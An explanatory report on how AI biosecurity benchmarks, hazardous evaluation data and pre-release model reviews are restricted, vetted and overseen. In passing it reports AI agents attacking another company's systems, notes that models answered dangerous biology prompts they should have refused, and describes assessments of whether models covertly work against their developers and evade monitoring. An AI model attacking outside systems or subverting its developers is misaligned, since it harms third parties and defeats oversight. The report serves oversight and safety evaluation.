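SecureBio disclosed less about its most worrying result. One theme in the Catastrophe Avoidance set accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the dangerous prompts that the four best-performing models answered when they should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. The researchers identify it only as "CA-1, anonymized for safety". Developers with access to the benchmark can find and fix the gap, while the public learns that it exists and how large it is.

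But the missing name makes the finding hard to interpret. Nearly all developers may have overlooked a dangerous subject, as SecureBio believes, or the question writers may have counted as dangerous some material that most developers consider acceptable. The second explanation is less likely given the consensus reviews and because SecureBio developed its categories with several outside organizations, including the research institute RAND, but a reader without access still has to take SecureBio's word for it.

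### SPIKE-Bench: reviewing each request

In August 2026, a group based mainly at Peking University released SPIKE-Bench, another biosecurity benchmark for language models. Its data-handling terms are more explicit than BioTIER's. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) write in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* that the evaluation code is public but the prompts are in a single gated dataset. They review access requests individually. Recipients must agree not to redistribute the prompts or use them to produce biological agents.

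The restrictions also cover the benign comparison prompts and the trained weights of a protective filter, which verified researchers can request through the same procedure as the hazardous prompts. The team does not publish the model outputs that its screening identifies as most concerning, and the terms include no procedure for requesting them.

Quan and colleagues point out that their prompts describe properties already documented in the open scientific literature. They restrict the prompts anyway, which makes sense if gathering scattered information into one place adds to the risk.

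Case-by-case review lets the owners consider who is asking and why, which an open download does not, but it depends heavily on the reviewers. The published terms give no criteria for who counts as a verified researcher, no deadline for a decision and no route of appeal. The ban on redistribution is also weak, because a copy posted anonymously may be impossible to trace to the recipient who shared it.

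### How held-back tests fail

Questions can leak without anyone breaking an agreement. To test a model through a company's online service, the evaluator has to send the company the questions. A full BioTIER run takes 5,420 queries per model. Unless the company agrees not to keep the prompts, it may end up with a copy of them, though not of any answer key. This applies even to questions the evaluator has never shared in any other way.

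To detect leaks, SecureBio puts canary strings in its evaluations, looks for tasks that have become public, and keeps hold-out sets that it does not share with outside organizations. Canary strings are distinctive pieces of text that let developers filter a document out of training data and let evaluators search for copies. SecureBio can also compare a model's performance on the shared and hold-out questions for signs that the developer trained on the shared ones.

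That comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard and the hold-out set is fairly large. With 32 hold-out questions, a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance. The hold-out questions also become less secure each time the evaluator sends them to a company's servers. An evaluator that wants to keep using this check for years will need to write new questions.

Samples can also misrepresent the whole benchmark. Owners usually publish questions they consider safe, so readers learn little about the hazardous ones. Technical limits can have a similar effect. Reflection AI tested its model only on VCT's text questions, leaving out 172 of 279, and warned that the result does not represent the whole test. The total of 279 also differs from the 322 questions announced in 2025, so two VCT scores may not cover the same questions.

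Errors in the answer key are harder to find when few people can see it. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the VCT key. The models may have been wrong, but as models become more accurate than the specialists who wrote the answers, it becomes more plausible that the key is wrong.

The virologists averaged only 22.1 percent on subjects they had named as their strengths, which also raises doubts about the questions and the answer key. SecureBio says the scores are low because each answer is a consensus of several specialists, which any one specialist often misses. Ambiguous questions or mistaken answers could produce the same result. The models' scores suggest that the key isn't mostly wrong, because a model would be unlikely to match a mostly wrong key 61 percent of the time unless it had seen the key or made the same mistakes. A smaller number of errors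 would be much harder to rule out.

Suppose 16 of the 322 answers, about 5 percent, were wrong. A reviewer with a random sample of 32 would probably receive one or two of them, but would have nearly a one-in-five chance of receiving none. The reviewer would also need enough expertise to recognize the mistake. Yet a model that answered all 16 questions correctly would lose 5 points because of the errors, about the same as the margin of error on the full set.

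The organization that writes a closed test often also runs it and publishes the results. SecureBio does all three with VCT and BioTIER. It also uses the BioTIER refusal set to help decide what to leave out of its public reports. If it misjudges a topic, the same mistake could affect the questions, the scores and the redactions.

Funding is another concern, because several AI firms helped cover BioTIER's development costs and SecureBio asks some companies to pay for assessments. SecureBio discloses this funding and refuses any that depends on the results. According to the BioTIER paper, the funders had no role in the prompts, methods or analysis. These are sensible protections against pressure from developers, but they would not reveal an honest mistake in the test.

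Having more people check the work would help with that. For WMDP, at least two experts from different organizations checked every question. For BioTIER, three AI models from different companies judge most of the responses by majority vote, and they were unanimous on about 96 percent of those. But their agreement does not show that SecureBio put the prompts in the right sets. A second organization could test that by sorting a random selection of prompts without seeing SecureBio's labels, then publishing how often its labels matched. It would not need to publish any prompts, but SecureBio would have to trust it with them.

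## Vetting researchers and writing access agreements

Anyone who shares restricted material has to decide whom to trust with it and on what terms. A Microsoft-led team faced this decision when it published a paper in *Science* in October 2025. The paper tested and improved the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The team thought some of its data and code could help someone cause harm, so it left them out of the paper and placed them with a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Scientists who want the withheld material apply to IBBIS.

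The Nuclear Threat Initiative launched IBBIS in 2024 as an independent organization based in Geneva. The files IBBIS holds are useful to both defenders and attackers, as are an AI developer's records of failed safeguards.

### How the IBBIS scheme came about

Fixing the screening software took much less time than deciding what to publish. Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist on the team, said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two and the team wrote its first paper within a month. The team then spent a year and a half to almost two years deciding what the paper should contain and how to release it.

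Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the team's consultation with government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that other scientists could reproduce and extend the work, while others urged restraint. The team's first submission to *Science* was cautious, and the journal rejected it because it described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

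The team then proposed that a committee decide who could have the sensitive details, and *Science* accepted. The journal had asked the US government for a comparable arrangement during the H5N1 dispute and never got one. Microsoft says this was, to its knowledge, the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

To decide what to restrict, the authors asked what someone could do with each item and whether publishing it would change the risk, given what was already public. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and one of the authors, said this comparison let them release more. The October 2025 paper includes much that the team had left out of a December 2024 preprint. The authors sorted the restricted items into three tiers by how much work each item would save someone who wanted to do harm, and put the software in the highest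 tier.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) used the same arrangement for a second paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, withholding their supplementary data as a potential information hazard and directing requests to IBBIS. The paper appeared in a different journal but came from largely the same team, so it is weak evidence that other researchers will adopt the scheme. Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with other holders of hazardous data.

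### Checking who is asking

Applicants to IBBIS provide their identity, affiliation and intended use. The difficult decision is how thoroughly to check these details. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, offers a detailed set of checks. It covers access to tools, such as AI models that predict how a virus will behave, but not access to evidence about what a tool can do. Because the checks concern the applicant, a holder of evaluation data could still use most of them.

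The framework has four risk levels. A user who wants the complete model, with its code, training data and trained weights, has to meet a higher standard than one who queries it through a service the developer hosts.

| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the complete model | Who may use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
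| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The developer establishes that a user is identifiable and legitimate by checking an email address or phone number and looking for a link to a relevant institution or group. If access also requires a reason, the developer can make a video call or inspect government identification, then look for publications, conference attendance or other signs that the user belongs to the scientific community. If access requires a specific project, the developer can ask for grant documents or contact someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

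Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from the way DNA manufacturers screen their customers. When an order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, the manufacturers check the customer more closely and often want signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

Checking with a second contact at the institution is probably the most useful of these checks for evaluation data. An institutional email address shows only that the applicant has an account there, as would a graduate student with a private purpose. Asking the student's supervisor would expose the problem if the supervisor had never heard of the project. But none of the checks can reveal intent, so someone with a real post and a plausible project would pass all of them even if they planned to misuse the data.

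Banks vet customers in a similar way to prevent money laundering, which is known as "know your customer". *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a three-tier version for biological AI tools. It argues that filtering a model's outputs works badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do. A finished test file is easier to filter because specialists can read it and remove the most hazardous parts before anyone applies for access, so vetting has to protect only the rest.

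### Applicants without a famous institution

Measures of legitimacy tend to favor established, wealthy institutions. Carter and Butchello found this concern among both DNA manufacturers and the experts they interviewed. The experts thought newer and poorer organizations would do worst, particularly those in the Global South. A publication record takes years to build, and a small laboratory may have no biosafety officer to sign a form.

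IBBIS tries to counter this by assuming at the outset that most applicants should succeed. Alexanian described the approach as looking at "what gets you out" instead of what gets you in. An applicant without a recognizable institution can explain why. If IBBIS refuses a request, it sends the applicant a list of reasons and invites a reply. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees also wanted a person to evaluate each case, because automated checks cannot handle an unusual explanation.

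These are reasonable answers, though a human reviewer can share the biases of an automated check and may apply them less consistently. Statistics on applicants' countries and institutions, and on the outcomes of their requests, would help show whether the approach works. By early December 2026, neither IBBIS nor Microsoft appeared to have published even the total number of requests received, granted or refused. Alexanian called the scheme a pilot and said she hoped a number of people would get access.

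Some qualified people may never apply. One interviewee told Carter and Butchello that scientists might hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Other interviewees thought researchers abroad might have difficulty using a platform run by the US government. A custodian in Geneva may attract more of these researchers, but the holder is still subject to export law, under which showing a controlled file to a foreign colleague can count as an export.

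### Who decides, and how quickly

An expert biosecurity committee at IBBIS reviews each request to confirm that the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Microsoft does not name the committee's members or give a deadline for reviews in its description of the scheme. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who want to use restricted biological search terms on its AI platform, says a review may take up to 30 days.

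IBBIS is a private organization, and nobody elected it to decide who may read scientific data. NTI raised the money for IBBIS's initial operating costs from philanthropic donors. Microsoft, whose scientists led the paper, endowed the access program. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page also lists Alexanian among the contributors to the research. A scientist who suspects that the paper is wrong must therefore request the evidence from an organization that employs one of the paper's authors and receives money from another author's employer. There is no sign that IBBIS has treated a critic unfairly, but without published figures, outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

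A public gatekeeper would have a clearer mandate, but might not give researchers access any sooner. Since October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act has given vetted researchers a legal route to the internal data of large online platforms. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 20, 2026, and that none had yet obtained any data. A European Commission official said the process was improving as guidance developed.

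A private custodian could also become more accountable without becoming a government body. IBBIS could keep a paper's authors out of decisions about its data, publish yearly totals and let an outside panel hear appeals. It already offers applicants a route of appeal, which the published terms of the SPIKE-Bench benchmark do not. The endowment may also help, because Microsoft intends it to support the program in perpetuity, so IBBIS should not need to ask the company for more money each year.

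### What the agreement prevents

Approved users sign an agreement, tailored to them and including non-disclosure terms, before IBBIS sends them anything. Carter and Butchello found no standard license for sharing biological AI tools, so someone drafting a similar contract has little to copy. In one of their unnamed case studies, which closely resembles the IBBIS scheme, the organization expected to spend staff time on every applicant and to pay lawyers to draft the agreements and deal with export controls.

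Other fields have published terms that a drafter can adapt. The Center for Open Science's *Paper Access Agreement* governs the use of journal articles in a single research project. SOMAR, an archive of social media data, has rules for research teams that use restricted files. PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal notices, lists the signed documents that the US Bureau of Justice Statistics requires for its confidential data. None of these covers hazardous biology, but they address many of the same ways of losing control of a file.

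| Clause | Published example | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized users | The Center for Open Science limits access to participants in one named project | An approved scientist giving the file to a colleague whom nobody has vetted |
| Permitted use | The same agreement defines the kinds of computer analysis it covers, and SPIKE-Bench forbids using its prompts to make biological agents | A recipient using the file for a purpose that the committee never considered |
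| No onward sharing | Carter and Butchello recommend this for tools at risk levels 3 and 4 | Informal copies spreading beyond the people who signed |
| Confidentiality | IBBIS uses non-disclosure terms, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics requires a pledge | Details slipping out in talks, papers or conversation |
| Data security plan | The Bureau of Justice Statistics requires one | Theft from a badly protected computer |
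| Training and ethics review | The Bureau of Justice Statistics requires proof of training and documents from an ethics board | Careless handling, and projects that the home institution has not examined |
| One environment for each team | SOMAR requires all collaborators on a project that uses Meta's content library to work in the same system | One member moving the work to a less secure system |
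| Built-in safeguards stay in place | Carter and Butchello suggest this for tools with screening or hidden identifying marks | A recipient stripping out the features that make misuse visible |

Carter and Butchello suggest asking for a real signature at the higher risk levels, instead of a click to accept the terms. A signature makes it harder for recipients to claim they didn't notice the rules. A holder could also ask the recipient's institution to sign, since a university can discipline an employee and will still be there after the employee leaves.

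A confidentiality clause that bars scientists from disclosing anything about the material also bars them from announcing that the original claim is wrong. The drafter can avoid this by listing what must stay secret and stating that scientists may publish their conclusions.

The paperwork need not take applicants long. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimates that a successful applicant spends about three hours on its security and ethics documents, and it expects about 55 approved applications a year, for a total of roughly 165 hours. The estimate excludes the bureau's own work, which may be the larger burden for a small nonprofit running a similar process.

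The more serious weakness is that no contract can recall a leak. The law may punish the person responsible, but anyone who copied the file still has it. The risk also grows with the number of recipients. If each has the same chance p of leaking the file in a given year, and they behave independently, then the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the data within a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 5 percent with 5 recipients, about 18 percent with 20, and nearly 40 percent with 50. Vetting and contracts lower the chance for each recipient. The holder can also limit the number of recipients for the most hazardous tier, or avoid handing out copies.

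### Working on data that never leaves

In a trusted research environment, the data stay on a secure system and researchers work with them there. Bloomfield and colleagues, who proposed the Biosecurity Data Levels, say health research proves that this works. They cite OpenSAFELY, which handles health data in England, and the platform behind the SAIL Databank. Approved users submit analysis code to run on the data, and only results that have passed a risk check can leave the system.

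Operators of these environments typically organize their rules under five headings, known as the Five Safes. A developer could apply them to a restricted set of virology questions and model transcripts as follows:

1. Safe people: the developer admits only reviewers whose identity and training it has checked.
2. Safe projects: each reviewer has an approved purpose, such as checking whether the marking was sound.
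3. Safe data: the system holds only what that purpose requires, so a reviewer who is checking the marking does not also receive the threat model.
4. Safe settings: the reviewer works on an isolated computer that blocks incoming internet connections and limits which software anyone can install.
5. Safe outputs: a person who is not part of the project reads the reviewer's notes and tables before they leave.

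Some environments also publish a log of every job run on the real data. For evaluation data, even a vaguely worded log would let outsiders see that someone had examined the evidence and how often.

The comparison with health data is limited, because a medical researcher can get useful statistics from thousands of patient records without reading any of them, while a reviewer has to read a virology question to judge whether it is fair. The environment can stop the reviewer from downloading a question set, but it cannot stop anyone from remembering an answer or photographing the screen. It therefore protects large files much better than short ones. Ten thousand pages of transcripts would be fairly safe inside it, but a two-page threat model would be little safer than on paper.

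A holder can go further and do the work on the outsider's behalf. Carter and Butchello describe a US national laboratory that has a detailed model of how epidemics would unfold in the country. When a federal agency wants information, the laboratory runs the scenario the agency asks for and presents the results in briefings, so the agency never handles the model. A developer could run a reviewer's analysis in the same way, but the reviewer would then have to trust the developer to run it honestly, and the developer's honesty is usually part of what the reviewer came to check.

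Under Carter and Butchello's framework, the vetting standard is one level lower for a hosted service, because the host can watch how people use the tool. A trusted research environment might justify lighter checks for evaluation data too. That would help applicants from less famous institutions, who may find it easier to accept supervision than to produce a long publication record. Lighter checks make more sense for large volumes of mildly hazardous material than for a document that is dangerous to read even once.

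Carter and Butchello's interviewees expected platforms for biological AI tools to be expensive to set up and maintain, and trusted research environments are still unproven for large AI training runs. An outside scientist may need to do training as well as read the file, for example to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Bloomfield and colleagues would not let anyone take away the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data, since the model might reproduce what it had learned.

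### Watching for misuse

Once people have access, the holder can keep an audit log of who opens or changes each file and when, with cryptographic signatures that make the entries hard to alter. Software can check for unusual behavior, such as a large download in the week before someone leaves a job or a login from an unexpected country, without reading anyone's work. The holder can also cap how much each user may retrieve in a given period, and a generous cap would barely affect legitimate readers.

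Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that these methods have limits. A log helps only if every system that stores the data keeps one, and institutions often resist the administrative work. Software that detects unusual behavior needs a good record of normal behavior, which hardly anyone has for this kind of data, so it may flag innocent users as suspicious.

Tracing a leak to its source is harder still. The holder can hide a different mark in each recipient's copy, a technique called watermarking. At present, these marks often do not survive editing, and a skilled person might plant one to incriminate somebody else. With text, a recipient can also remove the mark by rewording a benchmark question, which leaves all the hazardous information intact.

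Some data holders also plant decoys, false records that a legitimate user would have no reason to open. An attempt to open one can reveal an intruder immediately. In a set of biology questions, however, a convincing false answer might mislead an honest reviewer, and no one could tell whether an error in the answer key was a real mistake until the holder disclosed the decoys.

### Lifting restrictions and ending access

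Hazardous data can outlast the organization that guards them. IBBIS was less than two years old when it took on the *Science* material, so the arrangement includes a plan for trusted organizations to take over if it can no longer operate. Microsoft's endowment pays for storing and distributing the data and for running the program. The company modeled the endowment on a Stanford University study of AI that is funded for as long as the university exists. Microsoft does not disclose the endowment's size in its account of the scheme.

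A successor would also need the legal right to enforce agreements that users signed with IBBIS. Other custodians can secure this right with a clause that transfers each agreement along with the data.

The scheme provides for lifting restrictions when the risk subsides. Microsoft calls this "declassification", although no government classified the material. Its description includes no test for deciding when the risk has fallen far enough and no deadline for reviewing the restrictions. It also doesn't specify whether a user's permission expires or whether users must delete their copies when a project ends, though the signed agreements may cover both. The operator of a trusted research environment can end access by closing the account. If users hold their own copies, they can promise to destroy them, but the custodian has almost no way to confirm that they did.

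Restrictions without an end date are open to abuse. In 2024 the protein designer David Baker and the geneticist George Church warned that scientists might use biosecurity as an excuse not to share new methods, and urged funders, publishers and policymakers to discourage the practice. Baker had himself worked with Microsoft's scientists on the first stage of the project whose data IBBIS now guards, The Tech reports.

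The risk is greater if one system protects several interests at once. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans to use tiered access on its AI platform both for biosecurity and to protect clinical records, licensed data and proprietary designs. There are good reasons to protect all of these, but a scientist who is refused access might not know whether the reason was public safety or intellectual property. Giving written reasons for each refusal, as IBBIS promises to do, would make it harder to present a commercial motive as a security one.

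The history of the *Science* paper partly answers Baker and Church. The authors wanted to withhold more than they did, and the journal refused to publish until they offered a way to obtain the missing details. Now that the paper is out, *Science* has little power to make IBBIS release anything more. A fixed review date would help, particularly if the restrictions lapsed unless the committee renewed them and gave its reasons. AI developers face less pressure from the start, because they publish their own system cards and no editor can reject one for omitting too much.

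## Giving outside reviewers access before a model is released

A developer that wants outsiders to check a biological safety claim before release has to decide which reviewers to admit, what to show them and what they may publish afterward. It also has to leave enough time to act on a bad finding.

### What a biology reviewer needs to see

If a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, the reviewer needs a version without safeguards, because a refusal reveals almost nothing about whether the model has that ability. If the developer claims that safeguards keep users away from an ability the model does have, the reviewer also needs the version that the public will use. Versions with only some of the safeguards are useful too. If a model has been trained to refuse dangerous requests and also sits behind separate filters, a reviewer who tests only the finished product cannot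 tell whether both layers work or only one does.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving biosafety testers models both with and without these protections. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the company also had a panel of specialists try their own biological scenarios on a version that answers any request. The specialists rated how much the model would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice.

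A reviewer who checks the developer's own tests also needs the questions, the raw answers and the scoring rules. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 300 questions and answers 120 of the other 200 correctly. It scores 60 percent if the scoring leaves out refusals and 40 percent if it counts them as wrong. The higher figure roughly estimates how often the model would answer correctly if it never refused, and the lower one how often a user would get a correct answer. Without the scoring rules, the reviewer cannot tell which figure the developer reported. The raw answers might also show that some of the "refusals" gave away part of the answer.

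Reviewers can examine how the developer used test scores to decide on release, even if they don't repeat the tests. This reasoning includes what attacker the developer had in mind and why it thinks a given score falls below its danger threshold. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and records with outside assessors. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A review like this can expose a weak argument, but the reviewers have to trust that the developer ran the tests as described.

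Reviewers also send material to the developer. Running a private question set on a company's servers can leave a copy there, so OpenAI offers "zero-data retention where needed". A written promise gives reviewers some protection, although they usually cannot confirm that the company deleted the questions.

Outside reviewers can also leak information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sorts its information into six confidentiality levels. According to *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May attackers tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

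### SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a recent biological example with a full set of dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access began |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio receives access | 0 |
| October 30 | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings | 4 |
| November 6 | OpenAI supplies updated configurations | 11 |
| November 13 | SecureBio delivers its final report | 18 |
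| November 17 | OpenAI releases the model | 22 |
| December 2 | SecureBio publishes a summary | 37 |

OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the model, including one without biological safeguards and others with the full production safeguards. SecureBio ran its own benchmarks, including the BioTIER refusal test, and had its virologists question the model by hand. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

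The review found a gap in one layer of an early variant's safeguards. OpenAI supplied a corrected variant, and the production safeguards held throughout.

A reviewer with access only to the production version would probably have missed the gap. Starting early also helped, because SecureBio reported its first findings 18 days before release, when OpenAI could still change the model and have the change tested. OpenAI seems to have worked this way before. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final launch candidates.

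The end of the schedule was much tighter. SecureBio had one week with the updated configurations. It delivered its final report on a Friday, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. That may be enough time to confirm a fix, but a serious new problem in the final report would have forced OpenAI to either postpone the launch or release a model it had little time to correct.

The public summary appeared 15 days after release. The delay probably did little harm, since OpenAI had already replaced the faulty variant. If the review had ended with an unresolved disagreement, people would have been using the model for two weeks before they could read SecureBio's side of it.

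### Whether the standing arrangements cover biology

Anthropic and OpenAI set up longer-term arrangements with outside reviewers in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, after the company's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The fear of losing control of AI shaped what most of these reviewers study, and biology is a small part of their work.

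Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

Access that broad could include biological evidence, but METR has concentrated on other subjects. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, its proposal for this kind of work, covers misaligned models, the controls on them and how quickly AI accelerates research. METR's list of publications includes reviews of the misalignment and automated research parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, but no reviews on biology.

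A review of the biology in that report would have been useful, because Anthropic had disclosed a lapse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were missing from these chats for 11 months. A short test of a new model would probably not uncover this kind of problem, since it concerns how the company used its models internally. Someone with access to internal systems would have a better chance.

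Anthropic also works with the biosecurity specialists at SecureBio, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. METR has the broadest access but has published no biology review. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that reviewers need expertise suited to the systems they assess. METR could gain that expertise by bringing SecureBio's virologists into a joint review, if Anthropic agreed to widen their access.

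OpenAI named four embedded assessors on November 16, the day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of their work:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it.
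- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a separate assessment of its monitoring planned.
- Transluce will assess the company's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training.

None of these assignments is about biology. The program covers "safeguards", by which OpenAI means safeguards on models during training and internal use. SecureBio reviewed biological risk outside the program, so its terms may differ from those of the embedded assessors.

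Even within its chosen subjects, the program gives assessors less than Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic had also acknowledged the lack of standards.

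Talking to employees would matter in a biology review too, because they might reveal things a benchmark score cannot show, such as that a team dropped a difficult test or that a staff specialist disagreed with the threat model.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

The developer chooses the reviewer in all of these arrangements. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who work on its premises, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable for people who will read hazardous material, but a company could also use it to keep out a well-informed critic. Such misuse would be harder to hide if the company published how many people it turned down and the general reasons.

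For biology, developers also have few specialists to choose from. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now use the team. Sharing a reviewer makes it easier to compare the two companies' models, but a mistake in SecureBio's judgment could affect both.

Payment arrangements for outside reviewers vary. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or free use of its models, and never makes it depend on the result. METR accepts no payment for its assessments but accepts access and free model use. Transluce is also unpaid, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while maintaining that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic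 and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

A reviewer that refuses payment from the developer avoids one source of pressure but still depends on the developer for access, and it may not be invited back if it contests every redaction. Removing that dependence would require both money and access to come from outside the developer. Anthropic has set a target of December 15, 2026, for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

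### Who decides what to remove

| Reviewer and developer | Subject | Length | Main limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at OpenAI | Biological abilities and safeguards | 18 days from access to final report | OpenAI's 2025 terms for outside assessors require its approval |
| METR at Anthropic | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Just over 11 weeks | Anthropic can redact, but cannot veto findings |
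| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert control | Four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment tests | Six weeks | As for Apollo Research, and no results on internal-only models |

The assessments differ in difficulty as well as length, so SecureBio was not necessarily rushed in its 18 days. Its benchmarks were ready before it started, while METR had to interview staff and analyze company records. But a reviewer studying a developer's biological threat models, marking and internal practices would probably need a schedule closer to METR's.

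OpenAI's 2025 terms gave the company the most control. The contract excerpts it published required assessors to submit their work for written approval and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. SecureBio's summary discusses unreleased variants, so OpenAI presumably agreed to that disclosure or used different terms.

The terms in these excerpts protect business secrets better than they protect the public. One ends confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. Hazardous biological answers do not become safe after two years, and many would be hard to describe as trade secrets. A contract for a biology review needs a separate clause for hazardous material, with an end date that depends on the danger.

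OpenAI's embedded assessors have more freedom to publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The paper treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

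Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for assessors also include time to fix findings before publication. There is a strong case for granting this delay in biology, but it should have a maximum length, because an indefinite delay would let OpenAI veto publication.

Anthropic has no veto over METR. It can require redactions only within categories defined in advance, but it decides what falls into them, so much depends on how it applies them. Anthropic had a much wider right for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it could redact any non-public information. In a related assessment published the same day, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is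 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That work began in August, two months before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, so less may be redacted from later reports.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but, unlike Anthropic, thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. It could also tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material. Readers learned of the disagreement but could not see enough of the evidence to judge who was right.

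METR has also checked redactions. It read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed all five removals. Anthropic had labeled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR (2026) thought one of these contained no intellectual property and was instead commercially sensitive. Anthropic labeled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. METR concluded that disclosing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic without adding much to what the public knew about the risk, though it had a reservation about some information in one passage.

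A similar check would suit biology reports. A second specialist could read the full version and publish a verdict on each removal without repeating the removed content. Readers would then have some protection against a developer that labeled an embarrassing result hazardous. The specialist would need to know enough biology to recognize a real hazard, and should not be the reviewer who wrote the report. Under Transluce's agreement, the complete version instead goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can see everything OpenAI removed, but it belongs to the organization under review.

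Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to basing safety standards on judgments that outsiders cannot examine. Cotra was writing about loss of control, where researchers have no settled way to measure the danger. Biology is somewhat better off, because reviewers can publish a model's scores next to those of human experts. But the questions and answers behind the scores often have to stay private, so the public will be unable to examine part of the judgment even if everyone acts in good faith.

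### Government testers

The UK government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for biological risk before release. CAISI's voluntary agreements with major developers cover biosecurity as well as cybersecurity, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The British institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes weekly work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, with testers given tools unavailable to the public. A weekly exchange lets a developer fix each weakness soon after testers find it, whereas a single report at the end might arrive too late.

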